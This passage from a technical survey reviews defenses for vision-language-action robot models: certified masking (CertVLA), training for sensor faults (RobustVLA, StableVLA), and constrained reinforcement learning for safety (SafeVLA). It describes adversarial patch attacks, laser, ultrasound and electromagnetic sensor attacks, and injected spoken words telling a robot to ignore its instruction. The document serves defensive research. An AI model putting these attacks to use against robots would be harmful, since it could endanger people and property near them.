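With updates from the EDPA defense, the robot almost always fails under AGSD, as it does with the EDPA defense itself. An AGSD patch made for the original model is enough to cause these failures, so the attacker doesn't need the defended weights. With updates from SARF, the target policy resists both attacks about as well as a policy trained with SARF on that task.

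A company that reused one set of updates across all its robots would give them a shared weakness, so one new attack could affect the whole fleet.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* shares five of its seven authors with the SARF paper, so its results are not independent confirmation of SARF.

### Transfer on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues also transferred defenses between tasks on a PiPER arm running π0 with two cameras. They printed EDPA patches and ran 100 trials for each task and condition, varying object positions and camera viewpoints. Each task received EDPA-defense updates from two other tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

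| Task | No patch, no defense | Patch, no defense | Patch, SN-TRV | Patch, EDPA defense trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 55 | 59 |
| Open a drawer | 70 | 22 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack a cube | 64 | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

SN-TRV recovered a little over half of the success lost to the patch. With 400 trials per average, its gain over the undefended robot is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.7-point gap between it and the defense trained on each task could be. Transferring an update from a single task worked much worse than in simulation, with an average success rate of 27.5%.

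As in the earlier trials with SARF, there is no result for the defended robot without a patch. Zhang and colleagues mention new patches only for the simulated OpenVLA-OFT, so the attacker in the physical trials probably didn't adapt to the defense.

### Certifying an action against every small patch

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has tried. *CertMask* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that masks a different area in each of many copies of an image. The masks overlap so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch up to a chosen size. If the classifier's answers for these copies disagree and one answer appears exactly $k$ times, the method returns that answer as the certified prediction.

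A robot's actions are continuous, so two masked images rarely produce exactly the same action. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore check whether the actions are close enough. Each time the robot needs a new action chunk, CertVLA does the following:

1. Cover part of the image with mask $i$ and compute the action chunk $A_i$.
2. Add a second mask $j$ and compute $A_{i,j}$. Repeat this for every possible second mask.
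3. If every $A_{i,j}$ is close enough to $A_i$, execute $A_i$ and mark it as certified.
4. Otherwise, try the next first mask. If none passes, execute the action with the smallest recorded disagreement and mark it as uncertified.

At least one second mask, $j^\star$, covers the whole patch. If $x$ is the clean image and $x^\Omega$ the patched one, then

$$M_{j^\star}\big(M_i(x^\Omega)\big) = M_{j^\star}\big(M_i(x)\big)$$

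where $M_i$ applies mask $i$. The patch therefore has no influence on $A_{i,j^\star}$, and a certified action must be close to it. CertVLA doesn't need to know where the patch is. The proof also holds for any pattern on the patch, including one optimized against CertVLA itself.

Two actions count as close if

$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j}+\epsilon)$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the actions, scaled by the range of each number, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. $Q_{i,j}$ is the 95th percentile of this difference for the same two masks in episodes without an attack. Lu and colleagues use a separate group of clean episodes to set the tolerance $\tau$ so that a new clean episode fails the check with probability at most $\alpha$.

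In the main results, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the guarantee allows up to half of clean episodes to go uncertified. A smaller $\alpha$ would certify more episodes but would require accepting larger differences between actions. The tolerance depends on how much the model's actions normally vary under masks, not on how large an error would be dangerous.

### How large a patch the certificate covers

The proof covers one connected region that fits inside a square of $P$ by $P$ pixels. If the masks have side length $m$ and stand $s$ pixels apart, they cover every such region when

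$$P \le m - s + 1$$

Square masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, for example, cover any patch up to 38 by 38 pixels. A 224 by 224 image needs 25 of these masks. Checking them takes 27 to 651 model runs per action chunk, depending on how soon a first mask passes. A robot could do many of these runs in parallel, but they would still take much more computation than an encoder defense, which adds none.

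Lu and colleagues use $P = 38$ in one sensitivity experiment, but they don't state in the main text which value they used for their main results. A 38-pixel square covers about 3% of a 224 × 224-pixel image, so a certificate for that size would not cover the 50-pixel patches in Xu and colleagues' main tests. Xu and colleagues also found that patches do more damage as they grow from 2% to 10% of the image. With masks of a fixed size, CertVLA's success and certification rates both fell as $P$ increased.

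The limit is measured in pixels rather than centimeters, so a sticker that is within the limit from across the table can exceed it when the wrist camera moves closer.

### A certified action and a certified trajectory

Unlike an image classifier's label, a robot's action changes what the camera sees next, so a certificate for one action does not cover later ones. CertVLA certifies a whole trajectory only if every action chunk passes. If each chunk passed independently with 99% probability, a task with 30 chunks would be fully certified only 74% of the time.

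In a certified trajectory, each chunk was close to what the model would have chosen in the same situation with the patch masked out. Small permitted differences can add up, so the robot may still have taken a different path from the one it would have taken without a patch. CertVLA can also certify an unsafe movement, such as one toward somebody's hand, if the model would have made it without the patch.

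Lu and colleagues' certificate guarantees that the robot completes its task only if every trajectory whose actions stay within the tolerance ends in success. This condition would be very hard to check for a real task, so the experiments count both successful attempts and successful attempts in which every chunk was certified. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites, in percent. The texture attack places an adversarial pattern on an object's surface instead of using a flat patch.

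| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The certified rates were measured with particular attacks, and another patch could lower them by causing more checks to fail. Such a patch could not make CertVLA certify an action that fails the closeness guarantee. When a check fails, the robot carries on with an uncertified action. Stopping might be safer near people, but an attacker could then use a patch to halt the robot.

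Most of CertVLA operates while the robot is running. $Q$ and $\tau$ are set beforehand, without changing the model's weights. The training-time part is fine-tuning on images with two masks, which Lu and colleagues did only for OpenVLA. This should help because the robot always acts on a partly covered image, but the main results don't include OpenVLA without this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's 94.0% under attack is well above the 76.5% that Kim and colleagues measured for ordinary OpenVLA with no patch. Either the fine-tuning improved the model in other ways or the two tests differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the masks contributed.

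Lu and colleagues also tested CertVLA on a real robot arm running π0.5, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with a patch but no defense, and six with a patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes had a certificate for every action. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance.

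## Training for camera faults, changed scenes and reworded instructions

A robot's inputs can also go wrong without an attack. A lens gets greasy, a lamp burns out, somebody knocks the camera, or a user asks for "the mug" when every demonstration said "the cup". Training for these disturbances differs from training against patches because nobody has optimized the disturbances to make the robot fail. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 color values, and an attacker can adjust all of them in search of a combination that causes failure. Many ordinary disturbances vary in only one or two numbers, so training can cover much of their range by sampling values.

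### Three ways to train on a dimmed cup

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), a study of physical threats to VLA models, dims an image by multiplying every pixel by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pixel's brightness drops from 200 to 100.

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 2.0 cm toward the cup. The model predicts 1.9 cm when $\alpha$ is 0.9, 1.6 cm when it is 0.6, and 0.8 cm when it is 0.3. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 1.44.

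**Random augmentation** picks one of these versions at random and trains the model to output the recorded 2.0 cm. A third of the training uses the slightly dimmed image, which the model already handles well.

**Worst-case selection** computes the loss for every version and trains on the one with the highest loss, which here is $\alpha = 0.3$. This is the min-max objective from adversarial training, but computing three losses is enough to find the maximum among these versions.

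**A consistency loss** compares two outputs of the model with each other:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \lVert \pi_\theta(\alpha x, l) - \pi_\theta(x, l)\rVert^2$$

If the model predicts 2.2 cm for the normal image and 0.8 cm for the darkest one, the consistency loss is the squared difference, 1.96. Calculating it requires no recorded action. A model that always gave the same output would have zero consistency loss, so engineers add this loss to the imitation loss. *RoVLA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses several consistency constraints together.

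*One View, One Action* (2026) uses consistency between predictions to help a robot handle different camera viewpoints. Many VLA models predict movements relative to the robot's base, so they have to learn implicitly how those movements relate to the camera image. The method adds parts that predict movements relative to each camera, and its training encourages two predictions of the base-relative movement to agree.

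All three approaches assume that the disturbance leaves the correct action unchanged. This is reasonable when a cup is dim but still visible. But at $\alpha = 0.02$, the white pixel has a brightness of 4, and training on the recorded action teaches the robot to reach for something it can't see. Stopping would usually be safer near people. A model that learns to ignore lighting may also become less sensitive to color differences that its task depends on.

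### How RobustVLA trains on 17 disturbances

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested VLA models under 17 disturbances:

| What changes | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| Actions | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, constant bias, random flips to an extreme value, sudden spikes |
| Images | Gaussian noise, dead pixels, motion blur, color jitter, rotation, shift |
| Environment | External force, irrelevant objects, changing light |
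| Instruction | Different words, different sentence structure, distracting or garbled text |

Their training method adds two terms to π0's flow-matching loss, each with a weight of 1. The input term is

$$L_{\text{in}} = \max_{\eta}\ \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\ \omega(o)+\eta) - (A-\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the observation, including the instruction, and $\omega$ is one of the disturbances. The extra change $\eta$ can alter each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. For the cup, RobustVLA might dim the image, take three gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, and then train the model to produce the recorded movement. Guo and colleagues describe this as enforcing consistent actions, but the target is the recorded action, so it is closer to worst-case augmentation than to $L_{\text{con}}$.

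The output term disturbs the recorded action by an amount $\delta$ of at most 0.03 per number:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \max_{\delta}\ \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\delta,\ o) - (A+\delta-\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

The original loss keeps the model close to the recorded action, and $L_{\text{out}}$ trains it on the nearby action that it fits worst. For OpenVLA, RobustVLA shifts the action by at most one bin before converting it to tokens. But the image in $L_{\text{out}}$ stays the same. If motor noise pushes a real gripper to the left of the cup, the next image shows it there, and $L_{\text{out}}$ never trains the model on such an image paired with a corrective action.

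RobustVLA also has to decide which input disturbance to use at each training step. It treats this as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and picks the disturbance with the highest value of

$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ is how much disturbance $i$ has raised the loss, on a standardized scale, $n$ is the number of steps so far, and $n_i$ is how often the method has chosen $i$. Suppose that after 100 steps, Gaussian noise has $r = 0.5$ from 40 tries and dimming has $r = 0.2$ from 4 tries. The scores are 0.84 and 1.27, so RobustVLA trains on dimming. Noise has looked more harmful, but four tries say little about dimming. (The published pseudocode updates these scores with the negative of the input loss, which would favor harmless disturbances if taken literally. The main text gives the opposite sign, which fits the method's purpose.)

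### What RobustVLA gains

The table gives π0's average success rates on LIBERO in percent. BYOVLA is a runtime method that finds distracting image regions and paints over them with the help of other large models.

| Disturbance | No defense | BYOVLA | Random augmentation | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Actions | 44.5 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Images | 62.6 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
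| Environment | 74.8 | 75.3 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Instruction | 80.9 | 81.8 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

The headline gain of 12.6 points is relative to BYOVLA. Relative to π0 without a defense, the gain is 14.0 points, and clean performance fell by only half a point. On OpenVLA, the average rose to 47.6%, which is 10.4 points higher than with BYOVLA and 13.2 points higher than without a defense. The OpenVLA results don't include clean performance.

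About half of the gain over each undefended model comes from two of the 17 disturbances, Gaussian noise and dead pixels in the image. With dead pixels, π0's success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Under the other 15 disturbances, each model's success rate rose by about 8 points on average. A robot with a working camera but a loose joint would therefore benefit much less than the overall gain suggests.

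Random augmentation helped with images but made π0 worse at handling changed environments and instructions, so its overall average was slightly below the undefended model's. Guo and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to a few easy disturbances. RobustVLA without its selection rule averaged 69.3%, so choosing harmful disturbances added about seven points.

The method raised success from 78.7% to 91.3% on reworded instructions, such as "Retrieve the ebony bowl" instead of "pick up the black bowl". With distracting or garbled text, success rose only from 79.2% to 80.2%.

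Action disturbances remain difficult, as expected given the fixed image in $L_{\text{out}}$. The defended robot still fails almost half of these attempts. Doubling the limit on $\delta$ to 0.06 didn't improve the average, and clean performance fell to 93.9%.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 for four tasks on a real FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Without disturbances, every method succeeded in every attempt. With disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than ordinary π0's. Each method had ten trials per task for each of the four kinds of disturbance, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues didn't test external forces because these could have damaged the arm.

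More data narrowed the gap between ordinary π0 and RobustVLA but didn't close it. On one task, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials after 25 demonstrations, 60% after 50 and 65% after 100. RobustVLA reached 92.5%, 92.5% and 95%. Its advantage is therefore largest for users with few demonstrations, who are also the least likely to have recorded varied lighting and camera positions.

### Attacks on cameras and microphones

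Attackers can also cause sensor faults on purpose. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied eight such attacks. A laser can saturate the camera or add colored stripes to the image, and a projector can add false patterns. Electromagnetic interference can discolor lines of the image or join parts of different frames. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor used to stabilize the camera, so that the stabilization blurs a steady picture. The other two attacks use ultrasound or lasers to drown out a spoken instruction or add words to it.

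Lu and colleagues use random augmentation as the defense. They first train the model on clean data, then continue on a mixture in which 30% of the data contains a simulated camera attack of random type and strength. The table shows average success rates over the four LIBERO suites under medium-strength attacks, before and after the augmented training. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates action tokens one after another. The augmented training did not include the microphone attacks, and Lu and colleagues report only the success rates before it for those attacks.

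| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 → 73.7 | 97.1 → 96.4 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 85.5 → 85.8 |
| Laser blinding | 52.5 → 70.4 | 94.9 → 97.0 | 91.7 → 91.8 | 84.0 → 84.6 |
| Light projection | 42.5 → 45.2 | 95.8 → 96.2 | 90.7 → 91.8 | 85.1 → 84.9 |
| Laser stripes | 24.4 → 68.2 | 90.3 → 95.8 | 90.2 → 91.6 | 79.5 → 84.8 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 42.6 → 61.6 | 95.7 → 96.4 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 83.6 → 84.1 |
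| Truncated image | 4.2 → 15.6 | 74.6 → 93.2 | 83.8 → 91.2 | 80.8 → 82.3 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1 → 44.4 | 68.4 → 96.5 | 88.8 → 93.0 | 78.8 → 84.4 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 0.1 | 62.5 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
| Added spoken words | 46.8 | 1.8 | 78.3 | 85.5 |

The training helped OpenVLA most, although it still failed most of the time under projected light and truncated images. The newer models had less room to improve, except OpenVLA-OFT under blur and truncation. The size of any loss in clean performance is uncertain. For OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the clean figures before training exactly match those published by Kim and colleagues on every suite. They are probably not new measurements, so differences in testing could hide or exaggerate a small loss. The largest apparent loss is on the Long suite, where π0 fell from 85.2% to 77.4%.

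Simulation also seems to underestimate these attacks. On a real Franka arm, undefended π0 succeeded in all ten trials without an attack and in none of the trials with laser blinding. The attacked robots dropped objects, grasped the wrong ones and collided with their surroundings. Lu and colleagues report no trials of the defended models on the arm.

The paper suggests that π0 may withstand simulated attacks because it has memorized which movements belong to which scene. This would explain why it completed about 53% of simulated tasks under the strongest laser setting. A robot that repeats memorized movements can appear robust on the LIBERO benchmark but still fail to grasp a cup that someone has moved.

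There is little reason to expect training on damaged images to protect against microphone attacks. One attack drowns out the instruction with noise, so the model has to guess the task from the scene. On the Goal suite, where every task uses the same scene, π0 succeeded 4.6% of the time under this attack. More training can't recover words the model never received, so the robot would do better to stop or ask for the instruction again. The other attack adds words telling the robot to ignore its instruction and not move. It made OpenVLA-OFT, which has an added mechanism for following language closely, fail almost every time. Training the model to disregard such additions would be risky, because a person in danger might say something similar.

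### Changing the projector instead of the data

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no training set can include every disturbance, and that augmentation can make a model memorize particular noise patterns. They traced much of the performance lost on disturbed images to the projector, which normally passes on noise along with the rest of its input.

Their replacement filters channels. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that describes each image patch. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. The new adapter computes

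$$G = (XW_q)^{\top}X, \qquad A = \sigma(tG), \qquad Z = VA$$

where $W_q$ and $t$ are learned, $V$ is a transformed copy of $X$, and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. An entry of $G$ is large if two channels tend to be active in the same patches. Channels that respond to a cup's surface and its edge would be active together, while random camera noise is scattered over the image. $A$ then lets related channels through and weakens the rest.

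Fu and colleagues say that the gate for an unrelated channel is close to zero. In the printed formula, however, a zero in $G$ gives a gate of 0.5, which only halves the signal. The learned weights could push the gate lower, so the filter may still work as intended. Filtering can remove fine detail needed for precise grasping, so StableVLA adds the filtered output to that of an ordinary projector.

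The table gives success rates on LIBERO, in percent. The disturbed column averages success rates over up to 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at the three highest of five severity levels. StableVLA modifies VLA-Adapter.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 96.2 | 58.5 |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 96.6 | 79.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 95.6 | 73.3 |
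| π0.5 | 3 billion | 96.8 | 76.2 |

Fu and colleagues report a gain of 20.6 points over VLA-Adapter, a relative improvement of 35.2%. They added no disturbed data, but training did include mild cropping and color changes, so a slightly dimmed cup would not have been entirely new to the model. They also adjusted one training setting to the type of task, which may have inflated the results somewhat. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, the gain under disturbance was much smaller, from 1.96 completed tasks to 2.13.

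In trials on a real two-armed robot, Fu and colleagues added digital noise and blur, and covered the lens with oil or plastic. On average, StableVLA's success rate fell by 15.7 points, VLA-Adapter's by 36.1 and π0.5's by 34.4. But π0.5 had a much higher success rate without these disturbances. Subtracting the losses gives success rates in disturbed trials of about 48% for π0.5, 44% for StableVLA and 21% for VLA-Adapter. The new projector clearly improved the model it was built for, but a user choosing among the three might still prefer π0.5.

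### Do the gains extend to new disturbances?

StableVLA provides evidence that a change in architecture can help with disturbances absent from training. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on some disturbances helps with others by holding out some of its 28 types. The model first trains on increasingly severe disturbances, in the instructions and then in the images. It then trains on clean demonstrations alone to recover its precision. For an image dimmed by multiplying its pixel values by $\alpha$, severity is the relative change in those values, $1-\alpha$. The table shows the reported gains in success, in percent. For OpenVLA, they are the largest gains observed.

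| Model | Disturbances used in training | Held-out disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.60 | 7.77 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.48 | 13.81 |
| π0 | 16.49 | 5.58 |

Some of the benefit carries over, but for π0 it is only a third as large. Even this may overstate how well the method handles new instruction and image disturbances, since those used in training and those held out for testing come from the same catalog. Xie and colleagues also say in one passage that they reserve role spoofing, a kind of malicious text, for testing, and in another that they include it in training.

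RobustVLA's results suggest that transfer between different kinds of disturbance is weak. Performance under external force, which Guo and colleagues say was absent from training, improved by only 3.7 points on π0. A version trained with $L_{\text{out}}$ but not $L_{\text{in}}$ averaged 62.0% under image disturbances, slightly below the undefended model's 62.6%. It did much better with dead pixels but worse with rotated and shifted images. The version trained only on inputs improved by about four points under action disturbances. Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness in one area can benefit others, but this is true of only some pairs, so it can't be relied on. Lu and colleagues tested the *Phantom Menace* defense only on the camera attacks it had been trained on, so their results provide no evidence about transfer.

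### Do they also resist optimized patches?

*RobustVLA*, *Phantom Menace* and *StableVLA* report no tests with an optimized patch. RobustVLA comes closest because it optimizes $\eta$ against the model, but it changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. A printed patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255. StableVLA's filter relies on noise being unrelated to the objects in view, but an attacker could optimize a patch to activate the same channels as the gripper or the cup.

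Even an encoder trained on EDPA patches failed almost every time under AGSD, a different patch attack, so resistance to blur or dim light is unlikely to be enough to protect a model from patches. Guo and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test this by training a RobustVLA model and optimizing a patch against it.

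## Fine-tuning under a limit on expected harm

Training on dimmed or blurred images helps a robot carry out the demonstrated movement in poor visibility, but the loss contains no term for harm. Reinforcement learning lets engineers add one. The robot attempts tasks, usually in simulation, and training makes each action more or less likely depending on what followed it. Engineers can give the robot a safety penalty when it breaks something and keep it separate from the reward for finishing the task.

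### Maximizing reward within a budget

The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t \ge 0$, and moves to a new state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. One attempt at a task is an episode. The expected totals for a model with weights $\theta$ are

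$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

and training tries to solve

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b$$

where $b$ is the budget. If every collision costs 1, a budget of 1 allows one collision per episode on average.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but engineers have to guess the multiple. The robot may learn to finish sooner even when that causes collisions if the multiple is too small, or to stand still if it is too large. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) contrasts hand-picked multiples with methods that adjust the multiple during training.

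### How the multiplier changes

The adjustable multiple is called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - b\big)$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the model exceeds its budget, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without limit and push $\mathcal{L}$ toward minus infinity. If the model stays within its budget, the opponent's best choice is to make the second term zero, which leaves $J_R$. Maximizing $\mathcal{L}$ against this opponent therefore rules out every model that exceeds the budget and ranks the others by reward, as the original problem does.

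Training alternates between changing $\theta$ to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and changing $\lambda$ to lower it. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - b)$, so a downhill step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

If the limit on expected harm is 1, the measured harm is 3, the step size is 0.1 and the current multiplier is 0.5, the new multiplier is $0.5 + 0.1\,(3-1) = 0.7$.

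This can be enough to change the robot's behavior. Suppose it can choose between two routes, and each route's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost:

| Route | Reward | Cost | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10.0 | 3 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Careful route | 8.8 | 1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

Raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the careful route score higher than the shortcut. Once the robot takes the careful route, its cost equals the budget, so the multiplier stays at 0.7. If the cost later fell to 0.5, the multiplier would drop to 0.65 and reward would count for more again.

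*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a theorem that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value, but warns that knowing the right multiplier may not be enough to find the best behavior. With a budget of 2, the best robot in this example would take each route half the time. The right multiplier is 0.6, but at 0.6 both routes score 8.2, and so does every mixture of them. Neural networks add further error. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that with such networks the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee that even the average cost will stay within the budget.

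### SafeVLA: what counts as harm

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies this method to robots that move around a house and handle objects. The procedure has four stages: modeling the safety requirements, eliciting unsafe behavior, constraining the policy and assuring its safety with tests.

Fine-tuning starts from SPOC-DINOv2, a model that learned by imitation in simulated houses. The model receives two camera images and an instruction, considers up to 100 earlier steps, and chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm or moving the arm 10 cm. In the AI2-THOR simulator, it has to find an object, pick up an object in view, or fetch an object, which requires both finding it and picking it up. Each episode lasts at most 600 steps.

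In the modeling stage, Zhang and colleagues define five kinds of violation, each with a cost of 1:

| Category | What the simulator checks for |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined spot with few reachable points nearby |
| Blind spot | A collision with something the robot saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing items in a dense cluster while handling objects |
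| Critical point | Disturbing an object so unstable that a tiny push would move it |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching a listed hazard, such as a handsaw |

These checks can penalize behavior that a success rate does not measure. In one video published with *SafeVLA*, a robot without safety training successfully fetches a bowl, but it also shoves a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm.

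The costs are a rough measure of harm. Dropping an egg incurs the same cost as dropping a knife, and no category covers contact with a person. A robot that keeps driving into a wall can incur a new cost at every step, so a total of eight doesn't necessarily mean eight separate accidents. When a violation unfolds over several steps, the whole cost is assigned to the last step, and the training algorithm has to infer which earlier action caused the violation.

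### Provoking and penalizing unsafe behavior

The model can only learn to avoid violations that occur during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 150,000 generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects for the eliciting stage. The scenes contain many narrow corners, crowded shelves and precariously placed items.

A version trained in single-room scenes without these hazards had an average cost of 5.01 on the finding task, compared with 1.85 for the full method, and a success rate of 64.5% instead of 86.5%. The simplified scenes also lacked other rooms, so the missing hazards may explain only part of the difference.

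In the constraining stage, the budget is 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model with reinforcement learning for task success alone. For the finding task, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6, so the budget is 2.3. The budget is therefore a target for improving on an unsafe robot and isn't based on how much harm would be acceptable in a home.

The weights change through proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that discourages large changes to an action's probability in any one update. In simplified form, training makes an action more likely in proportion to

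$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big(\hat A^{r}_t - \lambda\,\hat A^{c}_t\Big)$$

where $\hat A^r_t$ is how much more reward followed the action than expected, and $\hat A^c_t$ is the same for cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$, reward has 67% of the weight and cost 33%. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the shares are 59% and 41%. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier rises.

(The min-max formula in the paper's main text leaves out $b$. Taken literally, it would raise the multiplier forever whenever there was any cost at all. The update rule in the appendix includes the budget.)

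On the finding task, the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first 1 million of the 15 million training steps, while the success rate kept rising slowly. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit achieved as high a success rate as the changing multiplier. The update rule also matters, since a variant called the augmented Lagrangian had a test cost of 3.33 on the finding task, which is above the limit.

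### What the constraint gains

The table shows success rates in percent and average cost per episode in houses not used in training. FLaRe-RS is a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs directly from the reward.

| Method | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-DINOv2 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
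| FLaRe | 82.2 | 12.4 | 91.2 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 63.7 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning for task success alone made the robot far better at fetching, but also tripled its safety cost. SafeVLA kept the gain in success and reduced the cost to below that of the original model. Even so, the fetching robot still incurred about eight violations per episode. (Another table in the paper gives its cost as 8.984 instead of 8.084, so one of the two is probably a typing error.)

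The headline figure is a cost reduction of 83.58% relative to FLaRe. It matches the reduction in the sum of costs on the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the fetching task, where costs are highest. The reported 3.85% improvement in success is also relative. The average success rate rose by about three percentage points, from 78% to 81%. With roughly 180 test episodes per task, this difference could be due to chance, but the reductions in cost are much larger.

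Most of the improvement comes from fewer collisions with furniture and walls. In a breakdown by category, corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA reduced their cost from 11.5 to 1.6. SafeVLA's cost for touching dangerous equipment was 0.065, lower than the original model's 0.218 but higher than FLaRe's 0.020. These contacts are rare, so the difference from FLaRe may be chance, but the method would allow a real increase. Zhang and colleagues formally define a separate budget for each kind of cost, but their training adds all five costs together and uses a single multiplier. A robot can therefore touch dangerous equipment such as handsaws more often and still meet the total budget if it hits walls much less often.

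### Unfamiliar scenes and impossible tasks

In the assurance stage, Zhang and colleagues changed the simulated houses' colors, lighting and materials. Success fell by only 1.5 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the task. The harm score for finding an object rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2. These scores are far below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes, but all exceed the limit of 2.3, which training had met only for the kinds of scenes it used. With changed colors, the harm score for fetching an object rose to 15.3.

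Reworded instructions also raised the cost. On the finding task, changing the sentence structure raised SafeVLA's cost to 4.0, more than any of the visual changes did. Synonyms raised it only to 2.5 but lowered the success rate from 86.5% to 74.9%. Synonyms affected FLaRe much more, cutting its success rate from 82.2% to 57.0% and more than tripling its cost to 41.5. Garbled instructions cut SafeVLA's success rate to 29.6%, but its cost was again only about 2.5.

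The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues set tasks that were almost impossible. SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 14.6 for the original model and 71.7 for FLaRe. SafeVLA often explored for a while and then stopped moving, while FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things without making progress.

SafeVLA's successful episodes still tended to have lower costs, with a correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.014). Zhang and colleagues treat this as no correlation because they required a p-value below 0.01, but their conclusion that safety has become largely independent of task success is stronger than their statistics support.

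SafeVLA was also tested on five new categories of unsafe behavior suggested by GPT-4, such as getting stuck in doorways or knocking objects over. Its total cost in these categories was 0.53, against 9.65 for the original model. However, the original checks already caught 95% to 100% of the new violations, so the test provides little evidence about hazards of a different kind, such as spilling hot water on somebody.

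Evidence from real robots is thin. Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but they don't report the number of trials, the success rate or the safety cost. They also used a separate model to convert the camera images into object positions and orientations, so the demonstration doesn't show that safe behavior learned from simulated images carries over to real ones.

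### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose a robot has a harm score of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in one. Its average score is 1, so it meets a limit of 1. Another robot that scores 1 in every episode has the same average. The multiplier update uses only the average, so it is the same whether a robot scratches the table in every episode or causes severe damage in one episode out of 100.

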